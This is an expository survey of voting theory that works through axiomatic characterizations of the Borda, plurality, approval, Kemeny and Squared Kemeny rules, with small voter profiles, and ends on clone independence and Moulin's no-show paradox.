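The best-known scoring rules can give different results with only two ballots. If one voter ranks the alternatives abc and the other cba, every pair of alternatives is tied one to one. Alternatives a and c each receive s₁ + s₃ points, and b receives 2s₂. Plurality elects the two extremes, a and c. Antiplurality, which gives one point for every place but the last, elects the compromise, b. Under Borda, all three tie.

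Young's first axiomatic result, also from 1974, used such cases to characterize the Borda rule. It needs two axioms in addition to neutrality and reinforcement:

- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins alone.
- Cancellation: if every pairwise comparison is a tie, all the alternatives win.

The Borda rule is the only winner rule that satisfies all four conditions. For simple scoring rules with three alternatives, cancellation on the two ballots above requires s₁ + s₃ = 2s₂, so the scores are equally spaced. Faithfulness requires first place to receive the highest score.

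The theorem assumes neither continuity nor anonymity. To see why anonymity is unnecessary, suppose two separate electorates have profiles x and x′ with the same pairwise margins. Let a third electorate have profile y, in which each ranking in x is reversed. Every pair is tied in both x + y and y + x′, so by cancellation all the alternatives win in both. By reinforcement, x + y + x′ has the same winners as x′, and also the same winners as x. The outcome therefore depends only on the margins, which do not depend on who cast which ballot.

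Cancellation is the most important axiom in this theorem, and it is also easy to dispute. In the two-voter example, someone who values strong support may think the alternatives that a voter ranks first should win, while someone who fears strong opposition may prefer b. Cancellation excludes both views by assuming that only pairwise comparisons matter, which a supporter of plurality has no reason to accept.

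Kelly and Qi (2018), in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, replace cancellation with a condition for a fixed number of voters. Suppose one voter ranks x immediately above y and another ranks y immediately above x. If both voters swap x and y, the winners should stay the same. Under a scoring rule, x loses the difference in points between two neighbouring places on the first ballot and gains the corresponding difference on the second. If all such differences are equal, as under Borda, these changes cancel. Borda is the only scoring rule that satisfies this condition.

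In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (1981), Nitzan and Rubinstein characterized Borda as a social welfare function, replacing faithfulness with monotonicity and allowing individual preferences to be intransitive. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) uses as its benchmark a version in which faithfulness requires the collective ranking to match the voter's whole ballot when there is only one voter. Donald Saari compared the ranking a scoring rule gives for all the alternatives with the rankings it gives for every smaller set of them. According to Merlin, he found that Borda produces the fewest inconsistencies among these rankings. Eric Maskin later characterized Borda with a weaker version of Arrow's IIA.

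### Plurality and the removal of alternatives

In 1978 Jeffrey Richelson gave the first characterization of plurality by this method. He let both the electorate and the list of alternatives vary, and added a condition called reduction to Young's four axioms. Under reduction, if every voter ranks y below x, removing y must not change the winners. Stephen Ching showed in 1996 that anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and reduction are enough without continuity.

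*Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto 2026) weakens reduction further. Its condition, 1-clone invariance, requires the winners to stay the same when a new alternative x′ enters immediately below x on every ballot. Plurality satisfies this condition because x′ is never ranked first, but Borda violates it. If two voters prefer x to y and three prefer y to x, Borda elects y. After x′ enters, the ballots are two xx′y and three yxx′, and Borda elects x, which beats y by 7 points to 6.

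For three alternatives, Young's theorem makes the proof short. Suppose one voter ranks a above b and another ranks b above a. By anonymity and neutrality, a and b tie. If a′ enters immediately below a on both ballots, they become aa′b and baa′. With s₁, s₂ and s₃ points for first, second and third place, a scores s₁ + s₂, b scores s₁ + s₃ and a′ scores s₂ + s₃. Since a and b must both still win, s₂ = s₃, and since a′ must lose, s₁ > s₃. These are the points plurality assigns, up to a change of scale.

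This is a surprising way to characterize plurality, which is notorious for splitting votes between similar candidates. If six voters prefer x to y and four prefer y to x, plurality elects x. If x′ then enters next to x in every ranking, and half of each group prefers it to x, then x and x′ have three first places each, and y wins with four. Goto's condition excludes this case by assuming that every voter prefers x to x′. He also considers newcomers that a fixed fraction of the voters with each ranking place above x. With four or more alternatives, and any fraction other than zero or one, the trivial rule is the only scoring rule that always preserves the winners among the original alternatives. Goto's theorem therefore does little to defend plurality against the charge of vote-splitting, but that charge applies to the other non-trivial scoring rules too.

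Dominique Lepelley characterized plurality differently in 1992, by requiring that an alternative win if more than half the voters rank it first. If n + 1 voters have the ranking abc and n have bca, then a must win. But b's score minus a's is n(s₂ − s₃) − (s₁ − s₂), which is positive for large n if second place is worth more than third. A similar example excludes rules that give third place more than second, so the two places must be worth the same.

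Salvador Barberà and Bhaskar Dutta showed in 1982 that antiplurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, monotonicity and top-invariance. Top-invariance requires that a winner remain a winner when a voter rearranges the alternatives above it. Plurality is the only rule that satisfies the other four conditions and the same invariance condition for alternatives below the winner.

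### Ballots other than rankings

Smith and Young assumed that each ballot is a ranking, which excludes approval voting. In Myerson's example, two voters both rank a first, b second and c third. One values them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the other at 1, 0.9 and 0. The first may sincerely approve only a, and the second both a and b, so a voter's ranking does not determine their approval ballot.

Myerson therefore allows any finite set of permitted ballots. His version of neutrality requires that, for every renaming of the alternatives, some exchange of ballots renames the winners in the same way. He assumes anonymity by considering only how many voters cast each ballot. He proves that every rule satisfying neutrality, reinforcement and continuity is a scoring rule in a wider sense, in which each type of ballot gives each alternative a fixed number of points and the highest total wins.

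Neutrality is essential to the proof. Myerson constructs a rule that satisfies reinforcement and continuity but is not a scoring rule. It has four alternatives and three kinds of ballot, red, yellow and blue. When the three colours are about equally common, alternative 1 beats alternative 2, alternative 2 beats alternative 3, and alternative 3 beats alternative 1, while alternative 4 wins the election. Scores could not produce this cycle, because an alternative cannot beat one with a higher score. Neutrality rules out such cycles in step 5 of Young's proof.

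The wider theorem covers both approval voting and the rule that divides one point equally among the alternatives a voter approves. Peter Fishburn's 1978 characterization of approval voting excludes the second rule with an axiom called disjoint equality, which requires that if there are only two voters and they approve no alternative in common, the winners are all the alternatives that either of them approves. Suppose one voter approves a and the other approves b and c. Approval voting gives each alternative one point, so all three win, as the axiom requires. Dividing the second voter's point leaves b and c with half a point each, so a wins alone. Fishburn's other axioms are neutrality and reinforcement. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 2006) lists his theorem among more than forty results on scoring methods. *Voting with Partial Orders*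 (Endriss and Fioravanti, 2024) reports that Brandl and Peters gave eight further characterizations of approval voting in 2022.

The type of ballot can also change which rule a set of axioms characterizes. Yohei Sekiguchi proved in 2012 that anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and faithfulness characterize plurality when voters can name only one alternative. *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (2022) derives this result from a generalization of Young's Borda theorem. Cancellation is not a separate axiom here because anonymity and neutrality imply it. If every pair is tied on such ballots, all the alternatives have the same number of votes, so the two axioms require a general tie.

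Endriss and Fioravanti let voters leave some alternatives uncompared. In one of their examples, a user prefers Instagram to Facebook, Facebook to TikTok, and Gmail to Yahoo, but cannot compare Uber with any of them. The user ranks no app above Instagram, Gmail or Uber. One extension of plurality gives each of these three a point. Another gives each of them a point for every app ranked below it, so Instagram receives two, Gmail one and Uber none. When every voter ranks all the alternatives, both extensions elect the same winners as ordinary plurality. Endriss and Fioravanti characterize the class of such extensions and several of its subclasses.

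Skowron and colleagues extended the theorem to committees elected with ranked ballots by adding one axiom, and *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) proves a similar result for approval ballots.

### The price: missing the Condorcet winner

In the seven-voter profile, b's score exceeds that of a, the Condorcet winner, by s₂ − s₃, so every scoring rule that gives more points for second place than for last place ranks b above a. According to Merlin, Condorcet raised this objection to all scoring rules in 1785.

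In this profile, plurality ties a and b, and a rule that gave last place more points than second would put a ahead of b. A smaller profile covers these cases too. Removing one voter with abc and one with bca leaves two abc, one bca, one bac and one cab. Alternative a beats both b and c by 3 to 2. But a and b each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so they have the same score under every list of points. No scoring rule, simple or composite, can elect a alone. Together with Young's theorem, this means that no winner rule combines anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement with Condorcet-consistency.

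Borda offers a weaker guarantee, which is that it never elects a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to each of the others by a majority. Smith, and later Fishburn and William Gehrlein, showed that Borda is the only simple scoring rule with this property. With n voters and m alternatives, a Condorcet loser receives fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 comparisons. Its Borda score is the sum of these counts, which is below the average of n(m − 1)/2, so some other alternative has a higher score. By the same argument, a Condorcet winner has an above-average Borda score and cannot come last.

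A defender of scoring rules can also question whether a deserves to win. The seven-voter profile consists of Condorcet's three ballots, abc, bca and cab, plus two abc, one bca and one bac. Condorcet's three ballots alone would produce a three-way tie, so by reinforcement the seven voters must elect whatever the other four would elect. Those four split evenly between a and b, but all four prefer b to c, while only three prefer a to c. Alternative b therefore seems to have the better claim among them, and a has a majority over b only because the three tied ballots are included.

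A defender of Condorcet can reply that two of those three voters do prefer a to b. If c withdrew, a would beat b by 4 to 3, and May's theorem would require a to win. This reply assumes that opinions about c should not affect the comparison of a with b, as Arrow's IIA requires. Borda's rule uses those opinions to measure how strong a and b are.

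## 1978 to 1988: the Kemeny rule and consistent rankings

Reinforcement and Condorcet-consistency conflict even without anonymity or neutrality, and nine voters are enough to prove it. Suppose a winner rule satisfies both, and divide the voters into groups of six and three.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 2 abc, 2 bca, 2 cab | 2 acb, 1 cab | 2 abc, 2 bca, 3 cab, 2 acb |
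| a against b | 4 to 2 | 3 to 0 | 7 to 2 |
| b against c | 4 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 5 |
| a against c | 2 to 4 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 5 |
| Condorcet winner | none | a | c |

The rule must elect at least one alternative in the first group. Suppose a is among the winners. In the second group a is the Condorcet winner and must win alone, so reinforcement requires a to win alone when the groups merge. But c beats both a and b by 5 to 4 in the merged electorate, so Condorcet-consistency requires c to win. If the first group elects b or c instead, renaming the alternatives in the second group gives the same contradiction. The second group becomes two bac and one abc for b, and two cba and one bca for c.

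Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, give a more general proof, which they credit to Bengt Hansson. Take any profile of n voters in which every alternative loses to some other, and double it. Suppose the rule elects v in the doubled profile, and w beat v by k votes in the original. Now add n + k voters who rank v first and w second, and n voters who rank w first and v second. Among the added voters, v is the Condorcet winner, so consistency requires the merged electorate to elect v alone, but w now beats every other alternative. The conflict therefore arises whenever there are three or more alternatives.

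Borda's rule satisfies reinforcement and elects a in the merged electorate, by 11 points to c's 10. A rule can also avoid the clash by producing a different kind of outcome. Young and Levenglick (1978) let the rule choose rankings, and later authors let it choose a lottery over the alternatives.

### Kemeny's median

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny studied how to combine the opinions of a group of experts into one consensus ranking. He derived a measure of the distance between two rankings from a list of axioms. The distance is the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings order differently. For example, the distance between abc and bca is 2, because they disagree about the order of a and b and the order of a and c.

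Kemeny proposed two ways to use this distance. The median ranking minimizes the sum of its distances to the ballots, and the mean ranking minimizes the sum of the squared distances. He did not choose between them. Young and Levenglick preferred the median because, unlike the mean, it respects pairwise majorities. If three voters have abc and two have bca, the median is abc, the majority's ranking. The mean is bac, which puts b above a although a beats b by 3 to 2.

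The median became known as the Kemeny rule. Every ballot either agrees or disagrees with a ranking on each pair, so minimizing total disagreement is the same as maximizing total agreement. The table shows the total agreement for the nine voters above.

| Ranking | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | **10** | 5 | 15 |
| acb | 8 | **8** | 16 |
| bac | 8 | 2 | 10 |
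| bca | **10** | 1 | 11 |
| cab | **10** | 7 | **17** |
| cba | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The Kemeny rule selects abc, bca and cab for the first group, acb for the second, and cab for the merged electorate. Reinforcement for rankings requires that if the rule selects any of the same rankings for two electorates, it selects exactly those shared rankings for the merged electorate. The two groups share no selected ranking, so the condition does not apply. Each group has a selected ranking with a at the top, but these rankings, abc and acb, order b and c differently.

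The Kemeny rule satisfies reinforcement for rankings because total agreement adds up across electorates, as scores do under a scoring rule. It also ranks a Condorcet winner first. Swapping two adjacent alternatives in a ranking changes only their relative order, so total agreement changes by the margin between them. If any alternative is immediately above the Condorcet winner, swapping the two therefore increases total agreement.

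### The theorem of 1978

Young and Levenglick proved that the Kemeny rule is the only ranking rule that satisfies three conditions:

- Neutrality.
- Reinforcement for rankings.
- The Condorcet condition for rankings: if a majority prefers v to w, no selected ranking places w immediately above v. If v and w tie, and they are neighbours in a selected ranking, exchanging them gives another selected ranking.

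Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, points out that authors often misquote the theorem with a weaker third condition, which requires only that a Condorcet winner come first. His most prominent example is a chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*. The weaker condition is not enough. For example, one rule takes the Kemeny rankings and keeps those whose top alternative is ranked first by the most voters. It is neutral, satisfies reinforcement for rankings and puts every Condorcet winner first. But if one voter has abc and another cba, all pairs tie and Kemeny selects all six rankings, while the new rule drops the two with b at the top. This violates the second half of the Condorcet condition, since the rule selects abc but not bac.

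The proof of the theorem begins much like Young's proof for the Borda rule.

1. If every pair ties, the Condorcet condition allows any two neighbours in a selected ranking to change places. Such exchanges can turn any ranking into any other, so the rule selects all of them. By the argument that Young used for Borda, the outcome then depends only on the margins, and anonymity follows.
2. As in Young's theorem on scoring rules, reinforcement extends the rule to fractional values, in this case of the margins.
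3. With three alternatives, consider the four simple patterns of margins in the table below. In the first pattern, c ties with both a and b, so c can move anywhere in a selected ranking, but a must stay above b. The second and third patterns work in the same way. In the equal cycle, neutrality requires the rule to accept or reject abc, bca and cab together, and likewise acb, bac and cba. The Condorcet condition excludes acb, because it places c immediately above b, so the rule selects abc, bca and cab.

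| Pattern of margins | Selected rankings |
|---|---|
| a beats b, all other pairs tie | abc, acb, cab |
| b beats c, all other pairs tie | abc, bac, bca |
| a beats c, all other pairs tie | abc, acb, bac |
| a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, by equal margins | abc, bca, cab |

4. Whenever abc is a Kemeny ranking, the margins are a sum of positive multiples of these patterns. Since abc is a selected ranking in all four, reinforcement requires the rule to select exactly the rankings common to the patterns in the sum. The Kemeny rule satisfies the same conditions, so it selects the same rankings. By neutrality, the same holds when some other ranking takes the place of abc.

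For example, if 4 voters rank abc, 2 rank bca and 3 rank cab, the majorities form a cycle, with margins of 5 for a over b, 3 for b over c and 1 for c over a. These margins are the sum of one equal cycle, four times the pattern where only a beats b, and twice the pattern where only b beats c. The only ranking selected for all three patterns is abc, so any rule that satisfies the conditions must select it. This ranking overrides only the smallest majority in the cycle, the 5-to-4 majority for c over a.

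With more alternatives, Young and Levenglick return to geometry and write each ranking as a square array of numbers, with 1 where the row's alternative ranks above the column's, −1 where it ranks below, and 0 on the diagonal. These arrays are the corners of a many-dimensional solid. Total agreement is a linear function on this solid, so any corner that does not maximize it has a neighbouring corner with a higher total. Young and Levenglick use the case of three alternatives to show that the hyperplane between the regions of two neighbouring rankings consists of the margins at which both have the same total agreement. Every selected ranking therefore has at least as much agreement as its neighbours, and hence as every other ranking. Finally, they show that the rule selects every ranking with the highest total.

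Young and Levenglick prove more than the theorem states. They weaken the Condorcet condition so that it applies only to an alternative that ties with every other one. Swapping that alternative with a neighbour in a selected ranking must give another selected ranking. Three neutral rules satisfy this condition and reinforcement for rankings: the Kemeny rule, the rule that reverses every Kemeny ranking, and the trivial rule that always selects all rankings. Adding faithfulness, which requires the rule to select a lone voter's whole ranking, leaves only the Kemeny rule. Although none of these conditions is stated in terms of majorities, together they imply that a selected ranking orders neighbours as the majority does.

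The weaker condition also isolates a difference between Kemeny and Borda. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates abc and another ranks them bca. Both prefer b to c, and a ties with both b and c. Borda gives b 3 points, a 2 and c 1, so it puts a in the middle. Kemeny allows a to stand first, second or third. The two rules therefore differ on whether the ties are evidence that a is of average quality, as Borda implies, or no evidence about where a belongs. Neither view seems obviously right, so this condition is as open to dispute as cancellation is in the theorem on Borda.

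### Local independence

Arrow's IIA excludes Kemeny, but a restricted form of IIA can replace the Condorcet condition. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, used such a condition to characterize the rule. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, divide it into two parts:

- Independence at the top: removing the first alternative in the collective ranking from all ballots does not change the order of the others.
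- Independence at the bottom: removing the last alternative does not change the order of the others.

The two parts together make up local independence. Young proved that the Kemeny rule is the only anonymous and neutral ranking rule that satisfies reinforcement for rankings, local independence and unanimity. Unanimity requires that if all voters submit the same ranking, the rule selects it.

The Kemeny rule satisfies local independence because the pairs that include the top alternative contribute the same agreement however the others are ordered below it. If the others had a better order among themselves, placing the top alternative above that order would improve the whole ranking. The same argument applies at the bottom and to any block of consecutive alternatives.

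The converse follows largely from the 1978 theorem. If the alternatives above and below two neighbours in a selected ranking are removed one at a time from the ends, local independence requires the order of the two neighbours to agree with the outcome of an election between them alone. In that election, equal numbers of opposed ballots produce a tie by anonymity and neutrality. Any surplus ballots are unanimous, so the majority wins by reinforcement. Neighbours must therefore be in majority order. Lederer's statement of Young's condition explicitly allows neighbours that tie in a two-way vote to exchange places, which gives the second half of the Condorcet condition.

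Full IIA would protect every pair, not only neighbours. In the cycle of nine voters, Kemeny selects abc. If a withdraws, b still beats c by 6 to 3, and if c withdraws, a still beats b by 7 to 2. But if b withdraws, c beats a by 5 to 4, and their order reverses. The same reversal occurs if b stays but every voter moves it to last place. The ballots become 4 acb and 5 cab, and Kemeny selects cab, although no voter has changed how they rank a against c.

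Young's *Optimal Group Decisions* describes local independence as a slight weakening of IIA. This is fair for three alternatives, where only the order of the first and last can contradict the majority. With ten alternatives, only 9 of the 45 pairs are neighbours in the ranking, and local independence does not guarantee that the other 36 follow the majority.

Simpler methods can satisfy one half of local independence. One class of methods repeatedly removes the alternative with the lowest score under some scoring rule from the ballots and places it in the lowest free position. These methods are independent at the bottom by construction. According to Boehmer and colleagues, Freeman and others showed in 2014 that, under a mild further assumption, they are the only methods that combine independence at the bottom with reinforcement for last place, which requires an alternative that comes last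 in two electorates to come last in their union. Repeatedly removing the alternative with the highest score gives the corresponding result for the top. Kemeny is independent at both ends but does not satisfy reinforcement for either first or last place.

### The most likely ranking

The Kemeny rule also has a statistical justification, based on Condorcet's view of voting as a search for the truth. Suppose that one ranking is objectively correct and that ballots differ from it because voters make mistakes. Endriss gives an example with two alternatives and twenty experts, each of whom has a 75% chance of identifying the better one. If twelve choose x and eight choose y, these votes are 3⁴ = 81 times as likely if x is better as if y is better.

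With more alternatives, suppose each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that all these judgments are independent. If r is the correct ranking, let A be the total agreement between r and the ballots, and D the total disagreement. The probability of the judgments that the voters made is then

pᴬ(1 − p)ᴰ.

With n voters and m alternatives, A + D is always nm(m − 1)/2, so this probability is proportional to (p/(1 − p))ᴬ. Since p/(1 − p) is greater than one, the ranking with the largest A, which is the Kemeny ranking, makes the votes most probable. The value of p affects how strong the evidence is but not which ranking comes first.

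Independent judgments can form a cycle, so a model of ballots that are rankings must exclude the judgments that do. Excluding them does not affect the result, because it multiplies the probability of the ballots by the same factor whichever ranking is correct. The resulting distribution of ballots is called the Mallows model. Each additional pair on which a ballot differs from the correct ranking multiplies the ballot's probability by (1 − p)/p, which is less than 1.

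The most likely ranking need not be very likely. In the cycle of nine voters, the total agreement is 17 for abc and 15 for cab, the runner-up. If p = 0.6, the votes are only 1.5² = 2.25 times as probable under abc as under cab. If all six rankings were equally probable beforehand, the probability that abc is correct is 47%.

The most likely ranking may also not begin with the alternative most likely to be best. Young points out that Borda sometimes gives a better estimate of the best alternative. In the seven-voter profile (3 abc, 2 bca, 1 bac, 1 cab), the total agreement is 14 for abc, 9 for acb, 13 for bac and 12 for bca. If t = p/(1 − p), the probability that a is best is proportional to t¹⁴ + t⁹, and the probability that b is best is proportional to t¹³ + t¹². Although abc is always the most likely ranking, b is more likely than a to be best if p is below about 0.59. Condorcet's argument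 therefore supports Kemeny for finding the correct order, but it does not always support electing the Condorcet winner.

The model's most doubtful assumption is probably that all pairs are equally hard to judge. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* relaxes it and derives a rule that is neither Condorcet-consistent nor locally independent. Suppose voters judge neighbours in the correct ranking correctly with probability 0.6, but first against last with probability 0.9. If three voters rank abc and two rank bca, then a beats both b and c by three votes to two, yet the votes are 24 times as likely if bac is correct as they are if abc is. This is because two voters would have made the unlikely mistake of confusing first with last if abc were correct, but none would have if bac were.

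Other assumptions about errors lead to other rules. Endriss reports a result by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that Borda finds the most likely winner if each voter ranks the best of m alternatives in place k with probability 2ᵐ⁻ᵏ/(2ᵐ − 1). The statistical argument for Kemeny therefore depends on its model of error, and it doesn't apply when voters disagree because they want different things.

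For such disagreements, Kemeny can instead serve as a compromise. Endriss describes it as the rule that finds the unanimous profile closest to the actual one, measuring distance by the number of swaps of adjacent alternatives needed on the ballots. Borda uses the same distance but requires unanimity only about the winner. Moving an alternative from place k to the top of a ballot takes k − 1 swaps, so the alternative that needs the fewest swaps in total has the highest Borda score. A defender of Kemeny must therefore explain why a compromise should minimize disagreement about the whole ranking, which is easier if the group needs a whole ranking.

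### What Kemeny gives up

A group that only needs a winner can elect the alternative at the top of the Kemeny ranking, but this rule violates reinforcement. The two groups of six and three voters both elect a, the first in a tie with b and c and the second alone, but the merged electorate elects c. Choosing rankings does not remove this conflict, because the consistency condition in the 1978 theorem applies only when the groups agree on an entire ranking.

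The Kemeny rule's other drawback is that it is hard to compute. Checking every ranking is easy with three alternatives, but there are about 3.6 million rankings of ten alternatives and 2.4 quintillion of twenty. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for many problems that have no known ones. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding just the Kemeny winner is NP-hard too. Boehmer and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-hard, and they worry that outsiders could not easily audit an election that used the rule.

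For any fixed degree of accuracy, approximation algorithms can find a ranking whose total disagreement is that close to the minimum in polynomial time. But since Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies the three conditions of 1978, any rule that can be computed in polynomial time must violate at least one of them, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution. Boehmer and colleagues expect that approximation algorithms would generally do poorly in an axiomatic comparison and that the public would find them hard to understand. These drawbacks matter more in a public election with many candidates than in a committee that ranks five applicants.

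### Scoring rules and Kemeny as one family

Scoring rules and the Kemeny rule both maximize totals, and Lederer's theorem characterizes a family that contains both, the bivariate scoring rules. Under such a rule, each voter gives points to every possible collective ranking, one pair of alternatives at a time. A ranking receives s(j, k) points if it places the voter's jth choice above their kth choice, where j is smaller than k, and loses the same number if it reverses them. The points s(j, k) are never negative and are positive for at least one pair of places. The rule selects the rankings with the highest total. The table gives the points for three places under four such rules.

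| Rule | First over second | Second over third | First over third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Borda | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kemeny | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubed distance | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The Kemeny rule gives every pair the same weight. Under a scoring rule, a pair's weight is the difference between the points for its two places, so in the first two rows the last number is the sum of the others. The rule based on cubed distance is neither the Kemeny rule nor a scoring rule.

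Lederer's conditions concern elections in which only some of the ranked alternatives are available. His main theorem is that a ranking rule is a bivariate scoring rule if and only if it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, continuity, reinforcement for rankings, a form of faithfulness for two available alternatives, and local agenda consistency. Local agenda consistency requires that if some alternatives are consecutive in a selected ranking, the rule must also select them in that same order when only they are available.

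Two further conditions separate scoring rules from the Kemeny rule. Agenda consistency requires that deleting the unavailable alternatives from the rankings selected for a larger set leaves exactly the rankings selected for the smaller set. Replacing local agenda consistency with this condition characterizes the scoring rules that never give a lower place more points than a higher one. Independence of infeasible alternatives requires the outcome to depend only on how voters rank the available alternatives. Adding it to the main theorem's conditions characterizes the Kemeny rule.

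Lederer illustrates the difference with seven voters, of whom three rank the candidates abcd, two bcda and two cdab, when d is unavailable. Borda scores computed from the full ballots are 11 for a, 12 for b and 13 for c, so the ranking is cba. If b becomes unavailable too, c still ranks above a, as agenda consistency requires. But the ranking depends on where voters place d, even though d cannot win. If every voter moves d to last place, the scores become 15, 14 and 13, and the ranking reverses to abc. The Kemeny ranking does not depend on d and is abc in both cases. However, it violates agenda consistency, because c beats a by 4 to 3 when only those two are available.

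Agenda consistency forces the weights to add up, so that s(i, k) = s(i, j) + s(j, k). The weights are then differences between scores. To see why they must add up, suppose three voters place a, b and c in places i, j and k of their ballots, in the rotating pattern of Condorcet's paradox. If the weights don't add up, the outcomes of the three two-way elections form a cycle, and no ranking of all three can agree with them. Independence forces every pair of places to have the same weight. Suppose one voter has a in place i and b in place j, and another has them the other way round, so that a and b tie. If the first voter moves them to other places in the same order, the tie must remain, so the new pair of places must have the same weight as the old pair.

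Lederer notes that, by Arrow's theorem, only dictatorships satisfy agenda consistency, independence of infeasible alternatives and Pareto together. Scoring rules and the Kemeny rule avoid this result by giving up different conditions. Scoring rules violate independence of infeasible alternatives because they use voters' opinions about unavailable alternatives, though they keep the order of the remaining ones fixed. The Kemeny rule ignores those opinions but violates agenda consistency, since the order of two alternatives can change when a third becomes unavailable.

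### Squared Kemeny

Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, return to the mean ranking that Young and Levenglick rejected. They argue that following the majority is the wrong aim in some applications. Suppose a traveller wants a list of hotels that weights price at 60%, reviews at 30% and location at 10%. Under Kemeny, any ranking with more than half the weight determines the outcome, so the rule returns the ranking by price, and reviews and location have no effect.

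Lederer and colleagues' characterization replaces the Condorcet condition with 2-rankings-proportionality. When the input consists of two rankings, this condition requires each selected ranking to agree with each input ranking on a share of the pairs they disagree on equal to that input ranking's weight, up to rounding. They prove that the Squared Kemeny rule, their name for Kemeny's mean, is the only ranking rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement for rankings, continuity and this condition.

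To see why squaring produces proportional influence, let the first ranking have weight w and the second 1 − w. Consider a compromise that differs from the first on t of the d disputed pairs and from the second on d − t. Squared Kemeny minimizes

wt² + (1 − w)(d − t)²,

which is smallest at t = (1 − w)d if t can take any value. Without the squares, the sum is a linear function of t, and its minimum is at t = 0 whenever w exceeds one half. Lederer and colleagues tested the rule on six hotels in New Haven, whose rankings by price and by user score disagreed on ten pairs. With a weight of 70% on price, Squared Kemeny followed the price ranking on seven of these pairs and the user scores on three.

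With more than two input rankings, exact proportionality can fail, but a weaker guarantee remains. Selecting a ranking with weight α would make the weighted sum of squared distances at most (1 − α)M², where M = m(m − 1)/2 is the largest possible distance. Squared Kemeny minimizes this sum, so the distance between its outcome and that ranking is at most M√((1 − α)/α). If the ranking has 80% of the weight, the outcome therefore disagrees with it on at most half of all pairs. The bound excludes no outcome when α is one half or less, but Lederer and colleagues prove another for large numbers of alternatives. It implies that the outcome is never the exact reverse of a ranking with more than a quarter of the weight. Under Kemeny, a ranking with 49% of the weight can be reversed completely if the other 51% belongs to the opposite ranking.

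This protection for minorities is incompatible with majority rule. If three voters rank the options abc and two rank them bca, proportionality requires bac, which places b above a even though three of the five voters prefer a. Lederer and colleagues think Kemeny's majoritarian behaviour is desirable in elections and when the aim is to find a correct ranking. They recommend Squared Kemeny when every input should have some influence, as when a hiring committee ranks applicants without knowing who will accept an offer.

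## 1987 to 2017: clones, abstention and choice by lottery

Two more axioms became prominent in the late 1980s. The economist Nicolaus Tideman required that near-copies of a candidate not affect the result, and Hervé Moulin required that no voter do better by abstaining. Some Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy Tideman's condition, but Moulin proved that none satisfies his own when there are at least four alternatives and enough voters.

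### Clones and vote-splitting

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman 1987) begins with Tideman's run for class treasurer at the age of twelve. His opponent was Michelle, and after a quick calculation he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If each girl's supporters all ranked the other girl second, Michelle would have beaten him by 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

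Two or more candidates form a set of clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. Michelle and Charlotte are clones here, because every ballot places them next to each other. Independence of clones requires that when one clone leaves the ballot, every candidate outside the set wins or loses as before, and the set contains a winner if and only if it did before. The axiom does not specify which clone should win.

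Under plurality, clones hurt a candidate's chances, except in special cases such as Goto's, where every voter prefers the original to its copy. Under Borda, clones can help, so a party could gain by nominating more candidates.

The Kemeny rule also fails. In the nine-voter cycle (4 abc, 2 bca, 3 cab), it selects the ranking abc, which overrides only c's margin of 1 over a. Suppose four copies of a replace it, in the same order on every ballot. Ranking all the copies above c now overrides four margins of 1, for a total of 4, while ranking c first overrides only b's margin of 3 over c. Kemeny therefore ranks c first, then the copies of a, then b, so replacing a with copies makes it lose to c.

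The alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff voting, is independent of clones. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate on it. Charlotte is eliminated first, her 11 votes pass to Michelle, and Michelle wins. When a clone is eliminated, its votes pass to the remaining clones, so the last clone has the same support regardless of how many there were. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that, among the rules that repeatedly eliminate the lowest scorer under some scoring rule, only the alternative vote satisfies an independence-of-clones condition. But it is not Condorcet-consistent, and a candidate can lose by moving up on someone's ballot.

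Tideman designed the ranked pairs rule to avoid both faults. It goes through the pairwise majorities from the largest to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. In the nine-voter cycle, it accepts a over b and b over c, rejects c over a, and elects a. Copies of a make no difference, because the rule compares individual margins and never adds them up. Tideman could prove independence of clones only when certain ties are absent. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) removed this exception with a special tie-breaking rule. Split Cycle, a more recent Condorcet-consistent rule, is also independent of clones.

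The axiom covers fewer cases than its motivation suggests. If a single supporter of Michelle had ranked Tideman second, the two girls would not have been clones, and the axiom would not have applied, even though the vote would have split just as badly.

### Moulin's theorem on abstention

Participation requires that no voter get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams showed in 1983 that the alternative vote violates it, which they named the no-show paradox. Suppose 3 voters rank the alternatives abc, 4 rank them bca and 6 rank them cab. Alternative a is eliminated first, and b beats c by 7 to 6. If two more voters with the ranking abc vote, b has the fewest first places and is eliminated instead, and c beats a by 10 to 5. The two additional voters have changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

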